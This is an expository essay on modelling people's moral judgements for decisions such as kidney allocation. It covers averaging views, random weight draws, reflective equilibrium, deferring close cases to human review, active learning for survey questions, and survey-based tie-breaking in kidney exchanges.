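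| Source of the 110 departures | Asked about the 110 again, the person rejects the model's choice in | Shown both choices, the person |
|---|---|---|
| Close calls | about 37 | has no firm view |
| A relevant fact missing from the model | 110 | stands by their own choice |
| A bias | 110 | accepts the model's choice |

Repeating the 110 questions is an easy way to find out whether most of the departures are close calls, but it doesn't distinguish a missing reason from a bias. To do that, somebody has to show the person both choices and trust what they say.

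The real participants probably departed from the models' predictions for more than one reason. They wavered mostly over close calls, but some of the models' errors must also come from having only a few hundred answers to learn from. If a hospital used a single model for everyone, 89% accuracy could instead mean that 11% of people reject most of its contested choices.

### Copying the average

Averaging many people's answers removes their individual lapses, so it suits cases where the unexplained part of their judgements is error. Boerstler and colleagues warn that it can dilute minority opinions. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton showed that averaging people's weights gives a minority less than its proportional share of influence.

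The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose 70% of people care only about dependants and 30% only about years of life gained, with both measured on comparable scales. The averaged weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The groups disagree when one patient has more dependants and the other would gain more years. Plot each disputed pair as a point, with the gap in dependants along one axis and the gap in years along the other. If the points lie evenly in every direction between the axes, the share of disputes that the minority wins is

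$$\frac{\arctan(0.3/0.7)}{90^\circ} \approx 26\%$$

If the two groups' weights point 150° apart instead of 90°, the share falls to about 13%, so the average reflects a minority's views less when the minority disagrees more strongly.

*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* proposes drawing weights at random instead. It uses the survey by Freedman and colleagues, but assumes people's weights follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's centre and spread. In a simulated exchange, the program draws a new set of weights whenever a patient and donor join, and uses it to rank the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. The weights represent a randomly chosen view from the population, not the donor's own. With eight types of patient ranked from 1 (best) to 8, recipients had a median average rank of 3.24 under this method, 3.66 when everyone's answers produced a single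 set of scores, and 4.06 with no priorities at all. All three methods matched about 62% of patients.

The comparison is biased towards the new method, because the ranks come from the same randomly drawn weights that the method tries to satisfy. A stronger argument for the method is that it gives minority views some influence in every kind of dispute. The drawback is that a patient may lose a kidney because the program drew an unusual view, perhaps a prejudiced one. Random drawing also makes sense only if the spread of views represents real disagreement. If some respondents were in a harsh mood when surveyed, the program would reproduce that mood.

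The Moral Machine started a public dispute about whether average judgements should guide policy. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving had ruled out distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex, although it allowed programming that reduces the number of people injured. The Moral Machine's respondents strongly preferred to save the young. The researchers said that regulators who reject this preference will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a driverless car kills a child, but they didn't claim that regulators must follow it.

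Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray replied in 2020 that the Moral Machine website had forced people to choose whom to spare. When they gave people the option of treating the potential victims equally, most took it. If they are right, a model could predict Moral Machine answers perfectly and still be wrong about what the public wants. The survey results are more useful for forecasting how people will react to particular deaths than as a rule for deciding who dies. Even then, an average is little help in predicting how the minority will react.

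### Copying one person, or that person's considered view

A doctor who wants help with routine decisions might prefer a model of their own judgements. Such a model avoids overruling anyone, but the doctor has to answer hundreds of questions, and the model will learn bad habits along with good ones. Freedman and colleagues point out that people show racial and gender biases that they reject. Designers can leave race out of the patient descriptions, as the kidney survey did, but bias can still enter through other facts associated with race.

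In a 2025 interview study, Keswani and colleagues argue that a good model should include the rules people have thought through and their deliberate shortcuts, but leave out the noise in how they apply them. To build such a model, researchers have to know which of a person's choices that person would endorse after thinking about them.

One way to find out is reflective equilibrium, which the philosopher John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start with the judgements they are most confident in, made calmly and without a personal stake. They look for principles that explain those judgements, then check what the principles imply for other cases. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they find less convincing, and they continue until their principles and judgements are consistent.

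Suppose a doctor says that nobody should be denied a kidney because of past behaviour, but she tends to choose against heavy drinkers. She might stand by her choices and revise the principle, so that drinking counts only if it threatens the new kidney. Researchers could then ask her to choose between a patient who never drank and one who stopped drinking ten years ago and whose new kidney would be at no extra risk. If she still prefers the patient who never drank, she has to revise the principle again or give up the preference.

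If reflective equilibrium worked, it would give designers a target other than people's first answers. Armstrong and Mindermann regard it as underdefined and disputed, like other proposals for working out what people really want. Two careful people may reach different equilibria, and one person may too if they consider the cases in a different order, since order affects even philosophers' judgements.

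Reflection is also easy to influence. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment on risky choices in which some participants changed their minds after hearing arguments for one answer. They may have found the arguments convincing or simply given in to them. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people's kidney choices varied with the kind and source of the feedback they received. A system that shows its own recommendation while someone is reflecting may therefore change the view it is supposed to learn. It would be safer to record the person's reasons before revealing the model's choice.

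Nobody can reflect at length on thousands of cases, so a model would still have to generalise from the few that people had considered carefully. The most useful cases to reflect on are those where a person's first answer differs from the model's prediction.

### Returning close cases to people

A model can also decline to decide when its prediction is uncertain. Suppose it gives the favoured patient a probability p, so the person would choose the other patient with probability 1 − p. If a human review always gave the right answer, the hospital should ask for one whenever

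$$1 - p > \frac{\text{cost of a review}}{\text{cost of a wrong choice}}$$

If a wrong choice is five times as bad as a review, the model should decide only when p is at least 0.80. A person would therefore review the first kidney example, where the probability for patient A is 0.60.

People waver most over close calls, so the assumption that the reviewer is always right fails in these cases. Asking the same person again may just produce another random answer. Review is worthwhile if, for example, the reviewer can look up more facts or discuss the case with colleagues, or if patients are entitled to a decision that somebody is responsible for. If the reviewer regards the two patients as equal, an open lottery would take less work and arguably be fairer. Boerstler and colleagues want developers to model when people may be indifferent.

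Returning only the close cases to reviewers also doesn't help when the model lacks information that matters to the decision. A model with no record of who has other chances of a transplant can select the wrong patient with 95% confidence. All 110 departures of that kind could be left to the model, while the reviewers spent their time on cases where either choice was acceptable.

Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the confident decisions. If 11% of these involve a missing reason, a sample of 50 has only a 0.3% chance of including none of them. If only 1% do, that chance rises to about 60%. Rare exceptions, like Meehl's broken leg, are the hardest for any audit to find.

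### Choosing questions with the wrong model in mind

All these designs depend on the answers researchers collect. Because people tire of long surveys, some researchers use active learning, in which a program chooses each question based on the earlier answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared this with choosing questions at random. They simulated people who answered up to 50 questions about pairs of cases, fitted a weighted sum to the answers, and tested it on 1,000 other pairs.

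The researchers tried two methods for choosing which question to ask next. In the first, they asked about the pair closest to the point where the current model would switch its answer. In the second, they kept track of many models that fit the answers so far and asked the question that should most reduce the uncertainty about them. This table summarises the second method's results, which were generally better.

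| Simulated person | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Fixed weights, with random errors mostly on close calls | More accurate, even with large errors |
| Slightly different weights at every choice | Mostly about the same |
| Changes priorities, 5 facts per case | Often recovers and overtakes |
| Changes priorities after 20 or 30 questions, 10 facts per case | Often about the same or worse |
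| Uses facts that the model lacks | Advantage shrinks as more facts are missing |
| Uses if-then rules | Little or no advantage |

Active learning works best when the usual formula, a weighted sum, is correct and departures from it are chance errors. If the person's priorities change, the program still chooses questions based partly on answers that no longer apply. If the person uses an if-then rule, the most informative questions for estimating a weighted sum may provide little information about the rule.

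The first two simulated people both give inconsistent answers, so a researcher who sees only that a person's answers are inconsistent may not know which of the two that person resembles. The right choice of method depends on which one it is. Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies, such as giving early answers less weight or letting one fact affect the importance of another, but most of these remedies require the researcher to know in advance what is wrong.

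The results come from simulated people with randomly generated weights, so they don't show how large the effects would be in a real survey, but they do show a risk that a good accuracy score can hide. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that data collected by active learning is tied to the model that chose the questions. If researchers later suspect that people were using a different rule, the program may never have asked the questions that would reveal it.

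### Breaking ties in kidney exchange

Using a model only where another rule leaves the decision open can limit the damage if the model is wrong. Freedman and colleagues did this for kidney exchanges, which help patients who have a willing but medically incompatible donor. Two such pairs can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient. Larger groups can exchange in a circle.

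Sometimes pair 1 could swap with either pair 2 or pair 3. Both options give two people a transplant, and ordinary matching software may choose between them arbitrarily. Freedman and colleagues first ran the matching program to find the largest possible number of transplants, Q. They then ran it again with scores from their survey, choosing the set of exchanges that maximises

$$\sum_{\text{matched patients}} \text{score} \quad \text{with at least } Q \text{ transplants}$$

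A high-scoring patient can therefore never displace two others. The researchers chose not to use the scores for such trade-offs because they had only asked people to compare one patient with another.

In 20 simulations of five years each, the ordinary program and the one with scores both matched about 62% of pairs. But with the scores, the most popular patients (aged 30, light drinkers, no other major illness) got a match nearly twice as often as the least popular (aged 70, heavy drinkers, with skin cancer in remission). Almost all the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. A rule that only breaks ties can greatly change these patients' chances of a transplant.

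The most popular type had a score of 1 and the next a score of 0.236, but replacing the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on) barely changed the results. Errors in the estimated scores are therefore mostly harmless unless they change the order.

The order of the patient types may be less certain than this suggests. Freedman and colleagues also estimated scores from a weighted sum of age, drinking and cancer, and the published figures reverse three neighbouring pairs of patient types. For example, they place a young heavy drinker without cancer above a young light drinker whose cancer is in remission, although respondents preferred the light drinker. Some of the published labels may be wrong. If they are right, which of these patients had priority would depend on which of the two methods was used to fit the same answers.

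Kidney exchanges that reject survey-based scores still have to make such choices. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees already set priorities in many exchanges, often in an ad hoc way that outsiders find hard to follow. In the United States, for instance, priority depends partly on whether a patient has previously donated an organ. Where no priority applies, the details of the software determine which patient gets the kidney.
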